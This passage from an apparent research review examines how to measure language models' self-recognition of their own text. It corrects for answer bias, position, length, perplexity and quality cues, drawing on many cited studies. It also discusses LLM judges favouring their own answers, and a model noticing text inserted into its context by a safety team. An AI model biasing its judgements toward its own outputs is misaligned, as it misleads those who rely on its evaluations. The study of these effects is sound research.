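In a separate task, the models had to choose the author of each text from a list of all ten models. Overall accuracy was between 10% and 11% for both lengths, close to the 10% expected from guessing. GPT and Claude models received 94.0% of the attributions for the shorter texts and 97.7% for the longer ones, although they had written only 40% of the texts.

A model can favour one answer when choosing among ten options, just as it can in a yes-or-no test. GPT-4.1 named itself as the author every time, so it was right about all its own texts and wrong about all the others. Only four or five of the models ever named themselves.

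The task also requires a model to know its own name. When asked who it was, GLM identified itself as Claude in half of the runs, and GPT-5 sometimes called "gpt-5" a fake model name. Such a model could recognise its own style and still choose the wrong label. A fairer score would compare how often a model gives a name to its own texts and to other texts, whether or not that name is correct.

### Correcting for the answer bias

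**Comparing the probability of "yes"** for the model's own texts and for other texts, as Ackerman and Panickssery did, removes a constant bias. But it needs access to probabilities, and it doesn't measure how often the model's answers are right. A model that answered no to every text could score 100% if "yes" were always slightly more probable after its own.

**Weighting the two classes equally** requires only the model's answers. St. Amand and colleagues average a model's accuracy on its own texts with its accuracy on other texts, so a model that always answers yes or always answers no scores 50%. They call the tendency to give the same answer regardless of source *attribution bias*. Equal weights stop this bias from producing a false positive, but the bias can still hide a real ability, as position bias can in a pair. With a = 3 and d = 0.5, a model claims 97% of its own texts and rejects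 only 8% of the others, so it scores 52%, compared with 62% without the bias.

**Swapping the answer tokens** cancels a model's preference for one token, such as the digit "1". St. Amand and colleagues show each text twice, with "1" meaning yes in one presentation and no in the other. The swap doesn't correct for reluctance to claim authorship, because that reluctance is present in both presentations.

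Using a single answer format can make a model's judgements look more stable than they are. Ackerman and Panickssery selected 734 pairs of texts in which Llama 3 had judged both texts confidently and correctly when answering yes or no. They then asked about the same texts with two lettered options, such as "Someone else" and "Me", varying the wording and which letter stood for which answer. With these options, the model was right only about 68% of the time.

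**Reporting hit and false-alarm rates** is the most informative option, because readers can calculate the other answer-based scores from them. As with position and length, converting the two rates to log-odds gives rough estimates of the bias a (the average of the two log-odds) and of d (half their difference). In the table, d is 1.05 for the reluctant model and 0.90 for the generous one, so the reluctant model is slightly more sensitive even though its equally weighted score is lower.

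A good report would give both rates separately for each source of other text and each assignment of the answer tokens. If probabilities are available, it should also give the comparison score, which is not interchangeable with the percentage of correct yes-or-no answers. For example, if the log-odds of "yes" are normally distributed with the same spread for both sources and vary independently, Llama 3's 65.8% on SAD would correspond to about 61% correct yes-or-no answers for a model with no answer bias.

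### Length and perplexity without a pair

The length cue remains when texts are tested one at a time, because a model can still judge whether a text is longer than is typical. In the earlier example, self texts averaged 60 words and human texts 40, both with a standard deviation of 10. A model that labelled every text over 50 words as its own would have a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%. With self and human texts weighted equally, its score would be 84%, not far below the 92% that the always-longer rule achieves on pairs.

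None of the four corrections helps with this. Swapping the answer tokens or weighting the classes equally leaves the 84% unchanged. Scoring each pair by which text gets the higher probability of "yes" can even restore the full paired cue, although the model sees each text separately. If that probability rises steadily with length, the longer text in each pair will always get the higher value, and the score will be 92%.

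Perplexity is also available as a cue when texts are tested one at a time. Ardoin and colleagues scored each summary separately and found that perplexity was an almost perfect cue with the original prompt. Leaving out the article and instructions weakens that cue, but it also hides which facts the writer chose.

Single-text tests therefore need the same normalisation as paired ones. Matching the lengths within every pair also gives the self texts and other texts the same distribution of lengths, so the remedies for paired tests work here too. A cue-only baseline for single texts needs a cut-off, such as 50 words. The experimenter can choose the best cut-off on half of the texts and test it on the other half, scoring it the same way as the model.

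### Why scores are lower on single texts

This is partly because a single text contains less evidence than a pair. If a model added up the evidence from both texts in a pair, the log-odds for the self text would be (a + d) − (a − d), or 2d. With d = 0.5, it would score 73% on pairs and 62% on single texts, even with no answer bias.

St. Amand and colleagues similarly suggest that pairs are easier because they give the model about twice as much text and let it see which features differ. In their single-text tests, they told the models that half of the responses were their own, yet most models still scored close to 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.0 80B ranked first and third on pairs but eighth and twelfth on single texts. Claude Opus 4.1 remained strong on three of the four types of task, and GPT 4.1 did well on all four.

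Some models appeared to improve on single texts, but a model that scores below 50% on pairs because it attributes the better text to itself can reach 50% on single texts by giving the same answer every time.

The scoring also halves the differences between rivals. It gives equal weight to the model's own texts and the rival's texts, and the result on the model's own texts is the same for every rival. If a model claims 20 percentage points fewer texts as its own from one rival than from another, its score against the first rival is only 10 points higher.

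In *Cognitive Surgery*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025, not the group that studied judges' preference for English) propose a different cause. They argue that a model's internal state distinguishes its own text from others', but that the final layer loses this distinction when it turns the state into probabilities for the next token. They tested three 8-billion-parameter models, from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, on answers to questions in fields such as medicine and law. Judged by their answers alone, the models averaged 39.4%, 48.7% and 48.8%.

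In Qwen, the internal states for self, human and ChatGPT texts formed fairly separate clusters. The researchers also converted these states into next-token probabilities and measured how much the probabilities differed between sources. The differences shrank sharply when the prompt included a question about authorship.

That drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probabilities should become more alike after a yes-or-no question even if nothing has gone wrong. The next token after a plain text depends on its subject and style, whereas the next token after the question begins an answer in either case.

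Zhou and colleagues then used labelled examples to find directions in the internal states that were typical of self texts and of other texts. They used these directions to classify each new text and pushed the model's final state towards the matching answer. Average accuracy rose to 83.25% for Qwen, 66.19% for Llama and 88.01% for DeepSeek. These figures mainly measure the added classifier, since it chooses the answer. Like the probe from Ardoin and colleagues, the classifier shows that the internal states contain information about the source, but that information could include length or formatting.

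Answer bias could still explain the two averages just below 50%. It can't fully explain Qwen's 39.4% if the test sets were balanced, because always giving the same answer would score 50%. Comparing the probability of "yes" after a model's own texts with the probability after other texts would show whether the models' outputs still carried some information about authorship. Zhou and colleagues scored only the answers, so their accuracy figures can't distinguish lost information from a strong bias.

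## Quality and human-versus-machine cues that remain

Two texts can match in length and perplexity and still differ in quality. For example, one program may crash, or one summary may get a date wrong. A model that attributes the better text to itself will pass a self-recognition test whenever its own text is better, even if the test shows each pair in both orders. If a person wrote the other text, the model can also pass by picking whichever text looks machine-written.

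### The quality heuristic

A model that claims authorship of whichever text seems better is using the *quality heuristic*. Davidson and colleagues found signs of this when they separated the results of their two-answer test by rival model. GPT-3.5 picked its own answer over Claude 3 Opus's only about 30% of the time, while Opus picked its own over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time. The models roughly agreed on whose answers were best, and their ranking resembled public leaderboards, with GPT-4 as the clear exception.

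This pattern held under the word limits described earlier. The overall results also stayed much the same when the researchers asked a model which answer it preferred instead of which one it had written.

The two percentages allow a rough estimate of how much quality mattered. If both models had the same taste and neither recognised itself, they would pick Opus's answers equally often, and their rates of picking their own would add up to 100%. The rates actually add up to 118%. Let *q* be a shared preference for Opus's answers, and assume that both models have the same sensitivity to authorship, *d*. In log-odds, 88% is 1.99 and 30% is −0.85, so

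- d + q = 1.99
- d − q = −0.85

which gives q = 1.42 and d = 0.57. On these assumptions, the shared preference was about two and a half times as strong as any effect of authorship. Even d may not be recognition, because each model could simply prefer its own kind of answer.

St. Amand and colleagues tested the heuristic with 13 to 21 models, depending on the format. The texts were summaries, programs, conversational replies and answers to sensitive questions, and each pair appeared in both orders. The researchers measured quality with Arena Elo, a rating based on people's votes between pairs of model responses. On the standard Elo scale, a 100-point lead means voters should prefer the higher-rated model's response about 64% of the time.

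The Elo difference between the judging model and its rival explained 23–34% of the variance in accuracy, after allowing for differences between judges and types of task. In the main paired format, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points of Elo advantage. The quality heuristic predicts a similar rise. If a model always claimed the response a typical voter would prefer, it would score 50% against an equal and 64% against a rival 100 points weaker.

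The same researchers also asked models which response was of higher quality, using a prompt almost identical to the authorship prompt. When shown pairs of texts, models that claimed their own text more often also preferred it more often, with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.61–0.89, depending on the type of task. With single texts, R² was 0.04–0.75, partly because scores in that format cluster near chance.

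These correlations don't show whether a model claims a text because it seems good or rates it highly because it recognises the text as its own. Fine-tuning experiments in the same study show that the second is possible. After three models learned to identify their own text, they chose it as the better text in a pair more often, by a median of 25 percentage points, although the training contained no questions about quality.

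For models without this training, the Elo results favour the first route. Many of them fell below chance against stronger rivals, and a model that simply recognised its own writing would have no obvious reason to do that.

### Rivals of equal strength

The quality heuristic doesn't explain all of the results. St. Amand and colleagues used their regression to estimate how accurate each model would be against a rival with the same Elo:

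accuracy at equal Elo = average accuracy − slope × average Elo difference.

In the main paired format, 21 of 23 judges had an estimate above 50%, and for 17 of them the whole 95% confidence interval was above 50%. Some models count twice because the researchers tested them with and without reasoning. The average estimate was 59.9%, and the highest was 78.4%, for Qwen 3.0 80B without reasoning.

Some of these estimates are extrapolations. Llama 3.1 8B has an estimate of 64.3%, even though it scored below chance on several types of task. Its Elo was 1211 and the closest Elo among its rivals was 1293, so it was never tested against a model with an equal Elo. Its estimate is right only if accuracy changes with Elo at the same rate for Llama as for the other models.

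The researchers also say that they did not control for length or correctness, and models with the same Elo can differ in both. Still, a preference shared by all the models can't easily explain why nearly all of them were above 50%. If every model picked the longer text as its own, wordy models would score higher and terse ones lower. The explanation probably involves something that differs from judge to judge, such as recognition, the low perplexity of a model's own text, or a preference for its own kind of answer.

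A more direct check keeps only rivals within 20 Elo points of the judge. With this restriction, the correlation between a judge's own Elo and its paired accuracy fell from 0.58–0.80 to 0.03–0.27, as expected if much of the stronger models' advantage came from quality. Some models stayed above chance, but few comparisons remained, and a larger share of those were between models from the same developer, which may write unusually similar text.

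Elo is also an average over many subjects, so two models with the same rating may not be equally good at programming. Matching each pair of texts on quality is more precise. With code, for example, an experimenter can run both programs and keep only pairs in which both pass or both fail.

### Adding up both sides of a pair

Another option is to have the two models that wrote each pair of texts both judge it, then add up how often each picks its own. Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) provide data for this in *Style, Not Self*. Five models wrote solutions to 257 short Python problems, and each model then tried to pick its own solution from a pair. The table shows the summed results for every pairing tested.

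| Pair of models | First picks its own | Second picks its own | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast | 81.9% | 41.1% | 123.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 | 83.9% | 31.0% | 114.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 | 81.2% | 29.3% | 110.5% |
| GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 | 78.8% | 30.5% | 109.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.1% | 39.5% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 | 50.0% | 45.1% | 95.1% |
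| GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.9% | 31.5% | 79.4% |

If both models prefer the same author's code, that preference raises one model's score as much as it lowers the other's, so the two scores add up to 100% if there is no recognition. The average sum is 105%, equivalent to an accuracy of 52.6%. The individual scores above 80% therefore come much more from preferences the models share than from recognition. In the last row, each model picked the other's code more often than its own.

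The shared preference was for longer and better documented code. Across the 14 results, accuracy correlated at 0.93 with how often the judge's own solution was longer. GPT-5 also always included a *docstring*, a short description of what a function does, while Grok did so in only 17% of its solutions. When Barkhordar and Thapa removed documentation and standardised the formatting and local variable names, GPT-5's accuracy against Grok fell from 81.9% to 45.2%. Always picking the longer solution would still have been right in 85% of these stripped pairs, so GPT-5 had apparently relied on the documentation. A test that equalised only length could have left that cue in place.

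### Telling sources apart without knowing which is oneself

When the other texts are by people, a model can succeed just by detecting machine writing. This is a concern for the Llama 3 8B chat model. After Ackerman and Panickssery equalised length, it could, for the most part, distinguish its own text only from human text.

They argue that true recognition would produce this result, because similar training gives chat models similar styles. But a model that only detected machine writing would produce it too.

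An early experiment in the project tested how well an outside observer could distinguish Llama 3's text from human text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given pairs containing one text of each kind and asked which was by "an AI model". It scored above chance on all four datasets. Compared with Llama 3, it did better on SAD, about as well on CNN and XSUM, and worse on DOLLY.

Sonnet had written none of the texts, so its results show that a model can pass these tests without recognising its own writing. Llama 3 may not have used the same cues, because Sonnet is much more capable and may notice differences that Llama 3 misses. Llama 3's better result on DOLLY doesn't prove self-recognition, because the two models answered different questions and Sonnet may have found that kind of text harder to judge.

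Comparing results on individual pairs would be more informative than comparing total scores. In the pairs Sonnet gets wrong, the human text presumably looks more machine-like than Llama 3's. If Llama 3 relied on the same cues, it should score below 50% on those pairs. A score well above 50% would suggest that it uses other cues, though these could still be unrelated to authorship.

The experimenter can also replace the model's own text with another model's. Suppose Llama 3 picks its own summary over a human one as the text it wrote in 70% of pairs. If it picks GPT-4's summary over the human one in 68% of pairs about the same articles, only two percentage points are specific to its own writing. Comparing the model's text only with other models' text would also remove the human-versus-machine cue, but would make the quality heuristic matter more.

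A model can also tell two sources apart but swap their labels. Barkhordar and Thapa showed GPT-5.3-Codex pairs of programs, one by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The model was right 7.8% of the time when asked which program was Opus's and 31.1% of the time when asked which was Gemini's. It answered both questions wrongly for 68.1% of pairs, compared with about 25% expected from random guessing.

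GPT-5.3-Codex may have made this mistake because it associated docstrings with Claude models in general. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a docstring in 98% of its solutions, but Opus did so in only 7 of 257. GPT-5.3-Codex may instead have attributed the more polished program to the model it judged stronger.

The same could happen when a model tries to identify its own text, and averaging would hide it. A model that scores 10% against one rival and 90% against another averages 50%, even though it distinguishes its own text from each rival's very well.

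### Baselines borrowed from self-preference research

Researchers who study self-preference also need to separate a model's bias toward its own answers from the quality of those answers. Their methods can be adapted to self-recognition, but their published results measure how models grade text, not whether models can identify its author.

#### Subtracting a gold judgment

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compare a judge with a panel of three other models. They call the panel's verdict the *gold judgment* and use it as a stand-in for true quality. Their DBG score is

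DBG = how often the judge prefers its own answer − how often the panel prefers that answer.

Qwen2.5-72B, for example, preferred its own answers to Llama 3.1 70B's in 52.3% of cases, while the panel preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5%. Qwen's DBG score was therefore −2.2 points, which is no sign of self-preference. Comparing Qwen only with Llama, which preferred Qwen's answers in 50.0% of cases, might have suggested a slight bias. The panel agreed with human raters on 74% of 100 test questions, so its verdicts only approximate human judgement.

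For self-recognition, the experimenter would subtract the rate at which the panel prefers a model's text from the rate at which the model claims it. If the model claims its text in 70% of pairs and the panel prefers that text in 65%, quality does not explain the remaining five percentage points. As with position bias, a strong effect of quality can hide a weaker effect of authorship.

A more serious problem is that a judge may be guessing. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had a DBG score of 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version, and Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models are less biased. But a judge that guessed would choose its own answers half the time, however bad they were. If the panel preferred those answers in only 8% of cases, the judge would score 42 without any bias towards itself.

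#### Swapping in an equally poor answer

The *evaluator quality baseline*, which Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) propose in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, deals with guessing directly. It uses cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's. The experimenter replaces the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's, and measures

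excess = probability of choosing its own poor answer − probability of choosing the other model's poor answer.

A judge that guesses has an excess of zero, because it chooses each poor answer half the time. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 62.0%, and its excess was 19.3 points. Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.5%, and its excess was only 0.3 points.

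Across 37,448 comparisons, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judges' general difficulty with the questions, leaving 10.4% above the baseline. On AlpacaEval, the set of instructions behind the Qwen results above, the order of the two models reversed, with an excess of −0.2 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 9.2 points for the 14-billion-parameter model.

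They also repeated the news summary experiments of Arjun Panickssery and colleagues. GPT-4 gave other models' inferior summaries a higher probability than its own inferior ones, by 17.8 points on CNN and 22.8 on XSUM. These figures come from only 59 and 104 summaries, and GPT-5 judged which summaries were inferior.

The matching is coarse, because two answers can both be worse than the rival's without being equally bad. But large mismatches in general ability are unlikely, because across judges and datasets, the win rate of a judge's answers against the rival's correlated strongly (0.85) with that of the substitutes' answers.

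This design would also work well for self-recognition tests. The experimenter would keep the rival text, replace the self text with one of similar quality by another model, and ask the authorship question before and after the replacement. If a human wrote the rival text, the replacement would also control for the human-versus-machine cue, as in the GPT-4 example above. The 10.4% is not an estimate of recognition, because the judges were choosing the better answer.

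#### Using a neutral judge

Barkhordar and Thapa also ran a blind quality test on their Python solutions. Claude Haiku preferred its own code to DeepSeek's in 75.2% of pairs, while Gemini, as a neutral judge, preferred Claude Haiku's in 63.4%. The gap was similar when the analysis included only problems that both models had solved or both had failed, so it barely depended on correctness.

But neutral judges have preferences too. When Claude Haiku compared code by Gemini and DeepSeek and only one solution had a docstring, it chose that solution 76% of the time. Much of its apparent preference for its own code was probably a preference for documentation. A baseline for self-recognition should therefore use several neutral judges, since a gap between the tested model and a single judge may only reflect different preferences.

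### Rewriting the texts

An experimenter can try to remove the remaining cues by changing the wording, rather than measure them. Mahbub and Feng (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using multiple-choice questions about long passages, where each answer included an explanation. They wanted to reduce self-preference, but they also measured recognition.

One experiment replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. This small edit reduced self-recognition, especially in the more capable models, and made judges less likely to prefer their own wrong answers. Lower quality is unlikely to be the main reason, because the same edits changed judges' preferences much less when the answers came from other models.

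They then had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer so that both answers would be in the judge's style. They expected recognition and self-preference to fall further, but both rose. They attribute the rise to the judges choosing the answer they agreed with once the styles matched.

The paraphrase also makes the self-recognition question ambiguous. The judge has now worded both answers, so only the content can indicate which one was originally its own. The content was a very strong cue in this experiment because Mahbub and Feng analysed only pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Using pairs that reach the same conclusion would weaken that cue, though the explanations could still mention different facts.

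Having a third model rewrite both texts avoids the ambiguity. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style, the DBG score of base Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, but they did not test recognition.

Fixed rules can rewrite code without affecting how well it works. The stripping procedure that lowered GPT-5's score left the pass rates of all five main models unchanged. Barkhordar and Thapa repeated 12 authorship tests on the stripped code. In some, models had to find their own code, and in others, code by a named model. Ten of the 12 results were between 44% and 58%, and none of these differed significantly from chance. In the comparisons they report, stripping also made the two solutions identical in 7–33% of pairs, which they excluded.

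The two remaining results were significantly below chance, and both tracked a difference in length that the procedure had not removed. A classifier trained on labelled examples could still identify the author of most of the stripped code, with accuracies of 93–96% on pairs involving GPT-5 and 58–83% on the rest. The rewriting had removed the cues the language models were using but left plenty of other information about authorship.

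## When a cue is a confound and when it is self-knowledge

The corrections described so far assume that a model has not recognised its own text if it merely picked the longer or more predictable one. The argument behind this assumption runs as follows:

1. The cue differs between the self texts and the other texts.
2. The model's choice depends on the cue.
3. Using the cue requires no knowledge of oneself.
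4. So the part of the score that comes from the cue is not recognition.

Experiments can settle the first two premises. A cue-only baseline measures how much the cue differs between sources, and changing the cue shows whether the model's choices follow it. The claim that using the cue takes no self-knowledge is harder to assess and more plausible for some cues than others.

Position is clearly a confound. The experimenter decides which text comes first, so a model that always picks the first text uses no information about how it writes.

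The usual argument for treating length as a confound is that a program that only counts words could get the same score. But someone who can see the labels decides whether that program picks the longer or the shorter text. Against human text, "always pick the longer" works on CNN but not on DOLLY. The tested model sees no labels, so it has to work out for itself whether greater length points to its own authorship or to someone else's. It could get this right by luck, because it likes long text, or because it knows how it writes.

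### The base model that got length backwards

Ackerman and Panickssery also gave the paired test to the base version of Llama 3 8B, using text the base model had generated. They expected it to fail because it had not gone through post-training. It scored at or near chance on texts cut to equal length.

The base model did even worse on the uncut CNN and XSUM texts. Its summaries were longer than the alternatives, and the researchers found that it treated greater length as a sign that someone else was the author. They say this explains the drop "at least in part", but give no figures for the analysis.

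Unlike the base model, the chat model took the longer text to be its own, which was usually correct. The base model apparently guessed what the difference in length meant, and guessed wrong. Ackerman and Panickssery conclude that a model must both notice such a difference and know what it means. They suggest that the chat model's use of length might have been "true knowledge of the kind of outputs it generates" rather than a confound.

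They have some further evidence that post-training supplied the link between recognising a difference in the text and claiming authorship. They found a direction in the model's internal activations that was, on average, more active for self texts than for human texts in both the base and chat versions. Stronger activation went with a higher probability of claiming the text only in the chat version, so the base model seems to have represented the difference without linking it to authorship. The link in the chat model was weak, though, with correlations of 0.11 for self texts and −0.13 for human texts on SAD. The texts that activated the direction most were cheerful and conversational, which would describe many assistants' output as well as Llama 3's.

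The length reversal by itself is weak evidence. A model can take longer text to be either its own or someone else's, so a guess has an even chance of being right. If both models had guessed, there would have been a one in four chance that the base model was wrong and the chat model was right.

#### The rival explanation

The chat model may prefer longer text. Models often claim as their own whichever text seems better, and longer answers often seem better to them. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured this preference for length in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, using a benchmark where a GPT-4 model compares other models' answers with those of a fixed baseline. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own normal answers when asked to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. Some of the added detail may have been useful, but the grader was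 not asked who wrote the answers, so it did not need self-knowledge to favour the longer text.

This rival explanation also accounts for why the chat model got the direction right. If post-training rewards long answers, it can teach a model both to write at length and to rate long text highly. The model's preference for long text would then favour its own answers, even if it had no information about how it writes.

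DOLLY offers a partial test, because the chat model still favoured longer text there even though its own texts were usually shorter. Across all the datasets, the chat model's text was usually the shorter one in seven comparisons. The correlation between length ratio and choice was positive in all seven, although in one the confidence interval included zero.

A model that knew roughly how long its own answers to DOLLY tasks were should not behave like this. But the model might have learned something cruder, such as "I write at length", which is real self-knowledge on CNN but false on DOLLY. The DOLLY result therefore counts against precise knowledge of length, but it doesn't show whether the model has crude self-knowledge or only a preference for long text.

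#### Experiments that would separate them

The table shows which text each explanation predicts the model will claim, if length is the only cue.

| Explanation | Own text is longer | Rival's text is much longer | After training to write briefly, if the model still rates longer text as better |
|---|---|---|---|
| It claims the text that seems better, and longer seems better | Own | Rival's | The longer text |
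| It has learned that it generally writes at length | Own | Rival's | The shorter text, if it has learned its new habit |
| It knows roughly how much it writes on this task | Own | Own | The shorter text |

Most of the CNN and XSUM comparisons fall in the "own text is longer" column, where all three explanations make the same prediction. Testing a model against rivals that write much longer texts would show whether it knows precisely how long its own texts usually are. The rivals should be other models given the same instructions, and the experimenter should vary how much longer their texts are. A model that prefers length would claim texts more often as they got longer, while one that knows its own length would most often claim texts close to that length.

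The last column describes a stronger test. The experimenter would train one copy of a model on short answers and another on long answers with similar content. Both copies would then see the same pairs of texts and judge which text in each pair is better and which one they wrote. If the copy trained on short answers rated the longer text as better but claimed the shorter one, its preference could not explain the claim. If both copies claimed the longer text, their use of length would look like a confound.

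Until someone runs such a test, a preference for longer text is the safer explanation of the chat model's behaviour. It accounts for both the success on CNN and the mistake on DOLLY, and the bias is already known from grading.

### Accidental differences and mediators

Even if the chat model does know how long its texts are, there may be good reasons to remove length from the score. Whether to do so depends on where the difference in length came from. In this diagram, each arrow means "affects":

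```
author's habits         -->  wording  -->  model's choice
author's habits         -->  length   -->  model's choice
writer's instructions   -->  length   -->  model's choice
order of the texts      ---------------->  model's choice
```

When a difference in length comes from the authors' habits, length is a *mediator*, a feature through which authorship affects the model's choice. But the difference can also be an artefact of the test's instructions. If an experimenter limits the model to 30 words but uses human summaries written without a limit, the human texts may be longer only for that reason, and a different limit could remove or reverse the cue.

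Removing an accidental difference repairs the test. Holding a mediator fixed changes the question. One of the invented models from the discussion of length scored 77% when its own text was longer in 90% of pairs, and would have scored 62% if the texts had been equally long. If the extra length comes from the model's habits, both numbers are correct:

- 77% is how often the model picks its own text when both authors write as they normally do.
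- 62% is how often it would do so using everything except length.

A safety team that inserts a weaker model's text into a stronger model's context would want the first number, because nobody will match the lengths in practice. The stronger model can notice the insertion whether or not its method counts as recognition. But that number is only useful if the length difference in deployment resembles the one in the test. The second number is more useful for finding out whether the model can recognise its own wording.

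Dubois and colleagues explicitly treat length as an "undesirable" mediator between a model and the grader's verdict, and estimate how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. Controlling for length this way is reasonable in grading, where length is supposed to be irrelevant to quality. It is less obviously right for self-recognition, since the amount a model writes is part of its style.

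The equal-length question may also have no reliable answer. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that such estimates need overlap in answer length, which AlpacaEval doesn't check for. It suggests creating that overlap by prompting models to write shorter or longer answers. In a self-recognition test, those answers would no longer show the model's default length.

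An experimenter can estimate how much of a difference is accidental by rewording the instructions. If the model writes 50% more than another author under several equivalent prompts, the difference is probably a habit of the model, but if the difference appears under only one prompt, that prompt's wording probably caused it.

A test also cannot hold every mediator fixed. Every feature that identifies an author, including vocabulary, punctuation and choice of facts, is a consequence of authorship. Equalising all of them would make the two texts identical, and any model would score 50%. The stripping procedure for Python code left some pairs of programs identical. A chance score after heavy normalisation may therefore reflect the procedure more than the model's ability to recognise its own text.

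### Perplexity as recognition or familiarity

Perplexity under the tested model looks more like self-knowledge than length does, because it measures how closely a text fits that model's predictions. But a text can also fit those predictions because the model has memorised it or because a very similar model generated it. These two cases help show what a model's claims of authorship depend on.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., 2026) tested both on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model. The model read one text at a time, with about 30 texts in each condition, and answered "Me" or "Someone else". The average probability of "Me" was about 0.85–0.88 for the model's own one-sentence summaries and close to zero for ordinary human summaries.

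It was also close to zero for famous human texts such as Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence. The model had memorised these texts and could predict them easily, so it would have claimed them if it claimed all predictable text. Its judgements therefore can't depend on predictability alone, which agrees with the weak perplexity correlations in the smaller Llama 3.

Famous texts are an easy case, however, because the model can also identify their authors. G. reports that it is good at recognising famous authors from short passages. A harder test would use human summaries with no known author. The experimenter could train the model on them repeatedly, without naming a source, until they were as predictable to it as its own summaries. If the model then started labelling them as its own, it would be responding to familiarity.

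By contrast, the model claimed summaries by its near-identical base version about as readily as its own. Familiarity would explain this. Knowledge of its own style would too, if the base model wrote in much the same way, because no reader can tell apart two authors who produce the same distribution of texts. This case is therefore a poor test of that knowledge, but it does show that the model wasn't identifying the exact version that generated the text.

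#### Comparing two probabilities

Probability can distinguish recognition from familiarity if the model makes a comparison. By Bayes' rule,

odds that I wrote it = prior odds × P(text, if I wrote it) / P(text, if someone else did)

Perplexity reflects only the top of the fraction. Suppose a memorised passage and a self text each have 40 tokens, with these invented log probabilities:

| Text | If the model wrote it | If someone else did | Perplexity under the model | Log of the ratio |
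|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised passage | −20 | −5 | 1.6 | −15 |
| Self text | −40 | −60 | 2.7 | +20 |

Choosing the higher ratio picks the self text, even though the memorised passage has the lower perplexity. A model that compared the ratios would be using information about how its writing differs from others', which is much closer to recognition than familiarity is.

G. suggests that Llama may do something similar, but calls the idea speculative. The evidence is an experiment in which G. told the model to act as various characters, such as a pirate or a dragon, and asked each character which texts it wrote. For the most distinctive characters, claims of authorship depended on how much more predictable the text was to the character than to the default assistant. In seven of eight cases, the assistant was among the three best comparisons out of 23 candidates. But G. found no equivalent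 comparison for the default assistant, the persona that ordinary self-recognition tests examine, and the base model was a poor candidate.

Interventions on the model's activations are similarly inconclusive. When G. pushed the activations in a direction associated with low entropy, the model claimed to have written nearly every summary, with a probability of about 0.99 for both its own and human ones. Entropy-related signals can evidently affect claims of authorship. But since the push raised both probabilities, it mostly made the model more likely to say "Me" whoever wrote the summary, and did not show that the model uses those signals to tell authors apart.

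*From Simulation to Enaction* offers another way to reconcile the findings on perplexity. A model's predictions can become more confident when it reads its own text, while its explicit answers about authorship rely on a different mechanism. In the supporting experiment, researchers asked Llama whether they had pre-written the start of its answer. Changing the model's stored record of the user's request could reverse its verdict, but the part of that change related to entropy and surprise had no effect. In that task, the model could compare the answer with what it had intended to write. A model that receives an old summary in a new session has no such intention to compare it with, so the finding may not carry over.

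### Thin and demanding definitions

How much to normalise depends on what "self-recognition" means. Panickssery and colleagues use "self" in a prosaic, deliberately thin sense, which only requires a model to distinguish its own outputs from other texts. They accept that a model might recognise itself by its verbosity, and say that verbosity would then be a valid explanation of the ability, not a confounder. Li and colleagues likewise describe the task as attribution based on "distributional regularities", which include a model's typical output length.

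Ackerman and Panickssery set a stricter standard, in which "true" recognition requires knowledge of one's own writing style. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could tell Llama 3's texts from human ones without having written any of them, so success at this task does not by itself show that knowledge.

Whether an answer is correct can depend on which of the two definitions is used. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote summaries as a pirate, its default persona gave them only a 0.05 probability of being its own. This is an error under the thin definition, because the same underlying model generated the summaries, but it is defensible under the demanding one, because the default assistant doesn't write like a pirate. St. Amand and colleagues list the meaning of "self" (the same instance, the same model family or any AI) among the design choices they did not test.

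| Correction | Thin definition | Demanding definition |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Required | Required |
| Length | Only for differences the test created | Required, unless a separate test shows that the model knows how much it writes |
| Perplexity | Not required | Required for general predictability, but not for predictability specific to the tested model |

Both definitions require correcting for order because it carries no information about the author. Even the thin definition requires correct labels. The base model used length to tell the sources apart but attributed the texts to the wrong authors, so it failed.

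Under the demanding definition, matching texts on perplexity under the tested model can remove too much, because that perplexity partly reflects the model's own habits. Matching on perplexity under a reference model is a better compromise because it leaves more of what is particular to the tested model. Someone who thinks that knowing a style means being able to describe it would still not count success on the matched texts as self-knowledge, and would need to ask the model for more than a choice between two texts.

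## Controlling for order, length and perplexity together

Correcting for order, length and perplexity one after another can go wrong, because removing one cue often changes another. A regression that includes all three avoids some of these problems, but only if, for each cue, the data contain enough pairs in which that cue favours the text the model didn't write.

### How the corrections interfere

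Cutting texts to equal length changes their perplexity, which can create a perplexity cue in a pair that had none. Suppose the first ten tokens of every text are hard to predict, with an average negative log probability of 3. The later tokens average 1.2 in a 60-token self text and 1.0 in a 40-token human text. Both texts then average 1.5, which is a perplexity of 4.5. If the experimenter cuts both to 30 tokens, the hard opening makes up a third of each text, and the perplexities become 6.0 for the self text and 5.3 for the human one.

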